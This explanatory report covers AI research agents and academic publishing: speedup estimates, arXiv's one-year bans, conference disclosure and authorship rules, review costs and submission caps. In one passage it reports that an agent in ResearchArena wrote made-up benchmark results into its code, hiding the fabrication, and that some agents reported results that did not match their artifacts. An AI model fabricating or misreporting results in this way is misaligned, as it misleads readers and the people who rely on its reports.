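In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Even the newest models did not meet Epoch's standard for its employees, and neither did the rest. The tasks were not research projects like those in the shadow evaluations, so the results don't show whether a new model would pass such an evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Until someone runs such a test on current models, the July results are best read as a lower limit on what agents can do now.

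### Faster research without full automation

Agents can speed up AI research a great deal before they can do all of it. Suppose that engineering takes a share $s$ of the time in a project and that agents make it $k$ times as fast, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

$$
\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.
$$

If engineering takes 70% of a project's time and agents make it ten times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or about 2.7. Even if engineering took no time, the factor would be only 3.3. Much larger gains would require agents to also choose the questions, respond to failures and interpret the results.

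This calculation may be too pessimistic because it assumes that the project stays the same. When experiments need few resources and a program can check the outcome, a system can make up for poor judgment by trying far more ideas. AlphaEvolve and ScientistTwo work this way, and the machine-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations shows that such a search can reach important results. A forecaster who thinks that most progress in AI comes from improving measurable scores should therefore give less weight to the failures in the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies consists of improving such scores.

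## Responsibility, authorship and disclosure

arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers post papers before peer review, holds each author fully responsible for a paper's contents, even if an agent ran the experiments and wrote the text. Its code of conduct, quoted in Research Information, applies this rule "irrespective of how the contents were generated". In the schedule project, the researcher would be responsible for the typo in the baseline's configuration file even if an agent had made it and no person had ever opened the file.

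### A year's suspension from arXiv

According to FlowingData (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced in May 2026 that arXiv bans authors for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model wrote. He reasons that readers can't trust anything in such a paper.

CERN Courier (2026) gives examples of such evidence, including references to nonexistent papers and leftover model comments, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. After the year, the author can ask for reinstatement. In some cases, arXiv will at first accept only work that has passed peer review elsewhere, typically until the author has submitted three such papers.

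Co-authors normally share the responsibility, but only if they agreed to appear on the paper. Adding people without their knowledge is serious misconduct in itself, and arXiv would generally refer it to their institutions. If a member of a team of thousands posts a paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main sanction to the team but may also suspend that person.

Integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv uses software to find suspect papers and takes complaints from readers. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that such tools don't stay useful for long, because AI systems change and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

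### One rule and three kinds of system

The responsibility is broad, but the penalty covers only the most visible carelessness. The schedule project shows how the rule would probably work for each kind of system:

| Kind of system | Error that could bring a suspension | Error that probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Citation-grounded writing tool | A reference to a warm-up study that doesn't exist | A real paper on warm restarts, cited for a claim about warm-up |
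| Research-to-paper agent | A note in the results section asking for the real accuracies | A baseline that trained for too few steps because of a typo |
| Autonomous discovery system | An invented reference in a paper written about the result | The luckiest of 200 schedules, reported as a real improvement |

The authors are responsible for all six errors. Moderators may soon find few errors to penalize in papers written with writing tools. Tay, a librarian, tested 100 references from tools that retrieve their sources and reports that these tools almost never invent a reference, because ordinary code checks each citation. The tools still cite real papers for claims the papers don't support, and a moderator would have to read the cited paper to notice.

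Research-to-paper agents can do more damage without leaving visible evidence in the manuscript. In ResearchArena, Kimi Code wrote made-up benchmark results into a program, so the manuscript needed no placeholder, and someone would have had to open the code to find the fabrication.

A discovery system may not produce a paper, and then arXiv's rule does not apply. If a person posts a paper about the winning schedule, that person is also responsible for the scoring program that selected it. This is reasonable, because choosing that program was one of the few things the person did.

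### What the conferences require

NeurIPS asks its 2026 main-track authors to describe their use of agents or language models if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method. Its example is a language model used as a search heuristic, so a discovery system clearly qualifies. Authors need not mention grammar suggestions, editing help or basic coding assistance, which covers much of what a writing tool does. Using an agent to run all nine experiments in a paper should count as important, but a researcher could be tempted to call it coding assistance.

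In its guidelines for papers on data sets and evaluations, NeurIPS (2026) holds authors responsible for text, figures and references and requires them to verify their citations. The previous year's policy allowed only humans to be authors, according to *NeurIPS LLM policy on authorship and disclosure* (2026), a third-party summary that quotes it. Authors who violate the conference's code of ethics can lose their publication, and the organizers may also inform their institutions and other conferences.

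ICLR required authors to report any use of a language model for its 2026 conference and threatened to reject papers whose authors hid extensive use. ICML let authors use AI tools in 2026 but held them responsible for their papers' content.

ACL (2026) had the strictest response to invented references. In final checks of accepted papers, it found more than 100 that cited non-existent literature. Software flagged the suspect citations, and senior members of the program committee confirmed that the references didn't exist. ACL then rejected the papers, although some authors had probably made travel plans, and sent them back to the normal resubmission process. It did this regardless of whether a person or a model had invented the references.

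NeurIPS had been much milder a few months earlier. In a statement quoted in *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a critical blog post from January, it said that incorrect references in 1.1% of papers would not necessarily invalidate their content. That is true, since the schedule paper's accuracies would be the same with a fake reference in the introduction. But a fake reference is also evidence of how carefully the authors checked everything else. In ResearchArena, the agents that produced more fake references also reported more results that didn't match the artifacts. This is weak evidence, because there were only three agents and the two faults may often have been in different papers. It still supports treating a fake reference as a reason to inspect the results.

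The strictest rule on writing applied to position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. NeurIPS (2026) required people to write these papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organizers ran the 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. They rejected 178 and asked for evidence that another 123 complied with the rule.

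To appeal, authors had to provide a version history with the draft before the AI edits, the draft just after them and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The organizers expect such audit trails to become standard.

The organizers treated undeclared use more harshly. A detector score of 0.5 was enough for rejection if the authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared it, while other authors risked rejection only at 0.8 or above. This gives authors a reason to be honest, which a disclosure rule without checks does not. However, the detector wasn't tested thoroughly enough for such a serious penalty. It flagged none of the permitted uses in the organizers' own trial, but that trial used only ten text samples.

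### Who gets the credit

Most publishers don't allow AI tools to be listed as authors, following the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journals. The committee's reason, as Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) explains, is that a tool can't take responsibility for the work. arXiv has the same ban.

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that an author must be someone whom others can hold morally responsible. Pennock applies this requirement even to work done with agents that can do research independently, however much of the work they did. Scientists who use agents therefore have to oversee them carefully, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the research afterwards. Pennock also objects to calling the tools "scientists".

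The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves both credit and responsibility for people. It warns that models trained on published mathematics often return results without properly citing the human work behind them. Naming the model as the author would hide that work further. The declaration also asks mathematicians to search actively for those sources and to say in the paper if they can't credit them satisfactorily.

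OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, lists only the company as its author. According to Computational Complexity, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended this choice by saying that the whole company had contributed, and that the people who prompted the model and checked the proof were only the last of many contributors.

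Papers at Agents4Science name AI agents as their primary authors. The argument for this is that the record should show who or what did the work. If a researcher types two sentences and an agent does everything else, a byline with only the researcher's name gives a false impression of the researcher's abilities, which could easily mislead a hiring committee. This argument doesn't depend on the agent being morally responsible for anything.

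Readers also use a byline to find out whom to ask when a result looks wrong. arXiv can suspend a person for a year, which people have good reason to avoid, but it is hard to see what that penalty would mean for an AI agent. A company can at least correct a paper and bear the consequences, although readers might struggle to find out which employee checked a particular step.

Both sides want readers to know what the AI system did, so they are closer than the dispute suggests. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks for a section on tools and computing resources in every paper. If that section is detailed enough, it can describe who did what, and a byline listing only people can identify who is accountable. The remaining dispute is mostly about prestige. Companies benefit when famous results carry their names, and the declaration criticizes the use of mathematics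 to advertise commercial AI.

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosures of AI use. The essay's own disclosure names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lists the tasks it was used for, such as searching for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and states that a person wrote all the text.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, says authors should normally disclose what the tools did without advertising a particular product. But experimental papers should name the tool. Kimi Code's papers in ResearchArena were far less reliable than Codex's, so a reader told only that "an AI agent ran the experiments" lacks important information about how reliable the paper is likely to be.

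Guo also proposes dividing credit by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and crediting what is left. For the schedule project, the researcher might get credit for thinking of the bump but none for the training script. This avoids rewarding people for work that anyone could now have an agent do. But the tools keep improving, so the same paper would earn less credit every year unless evaluators fix the date of comparison. They would also have to run the tools from that date or guess what those tools could do.

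### Nine dollars to write, twelve hours to review

Zhang and colleagues spent about $1,000 on the 117 papers in ResearchArena, or roughly $9 each. They estimated that FARS cost about $1,040 per paper, based on a reported $104,000 for its first 100 papers. The average for the full run of 166 papers was slightly higher.

If a conference gave each paper three reviewers who spent four hours each, the 117 papers would take 1,404 hours to review, or 35 working weeks for one person. Kong and colleagues report that FARS finished its first 100 papers in 228 hours, so reviewing them this way would take more than five hours for every hour the system ran.

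If an hour of expert time is worth $50, the reviews cost $600 per paper. That is less than FARS spent on a paper but more than 60 times what ResearchArena spent. The submitter pays none of it, because reviewers at these conferences are volunteers. A developer whose paper cost $9 to produce therefore has little reason to hold it back, even if its chance of acceptance is small. The chairs of the position paper track similarly complain that AI-written text leaves reviewers to do the checking that the authors should have done.

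NeurIPS reviewers also may not share submissions with any language model the conference hasn't approved. Serious misuse of AI in reviews can lead to rejection of the reviewer's own papers.

arXiv has a similar problem, although its volunteer moderators only screen papers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024. They generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five submissions.

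### Limits on submissions

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new submissions a month, with at most three active at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv works out better practices and improves its moderation tools. Before AI, the time it took to write a paper kept most people well below any such limit. Under the new limit, one person would need almost seven years to post the 166 papers from FARS's first public run.

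Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science on record to how much time volunteers have, rather than to how much science people do. Someone whose agents run analyses overnight may have more than two sound results a month, and even rejected submissions count toward the limit. The criticism is fair because the cap treats a careful paper and a $9 paper alike. But removing the cap wouldn't give the moderators more time, and a long queue would also delay the careful papers.

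So far the cap has not reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts October's total at 42,000, about 4% more than September's. Most of the growth may come from people who post only one or two papers a month. Prolific groups may also have divided their submissions among co-authors.

### Separate venues and a planned withdrawal

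Another response is to create separate venues for agents' papers. At Agents4Science, AI reviewers left human experts with 174 fewer papers to review, which would have saved about 2,100 hours at 12 hours per paper. AgentRxiv, described by Zhang and colleagues, is a preprint server where agents upload their reports and build on one another's work. It needs no human reviewers, but a mistake in one report can presumably spread to later ones.

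Separate venues for agent-written papers let readers know how the work was produced and don't add to the load on the main conferences' reviewers. They don't suit mixed work, such as the ALIFE 2026 paper, whose human authors checked, rewrote and took responsibility for an agent's draft. They also depend on honest disclosure, because a developer who wants the prestige of a main conference can still submit there without mentioning the agent.

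Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop to see how ordinary reviewers would judge them. They first obtained permission from the conference's leadership, the workshop's organizers and a university ethics board. They also decided in advance to withdraw all three papers after review, whatever the outcome, so that none would enter the scientific record. They thought publication would set a precedent before researchers had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating such work.

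Deciding beforehand mattered because a team would find it much harder to give up a publication after its paper had been accepted. The protocol kept the papers out of the published record but still used reviewers' time. That was reasonable for a useful experiment with only three papers. If every developer tested its system this way, reviewers would have the same workload as before but no papers to publish.
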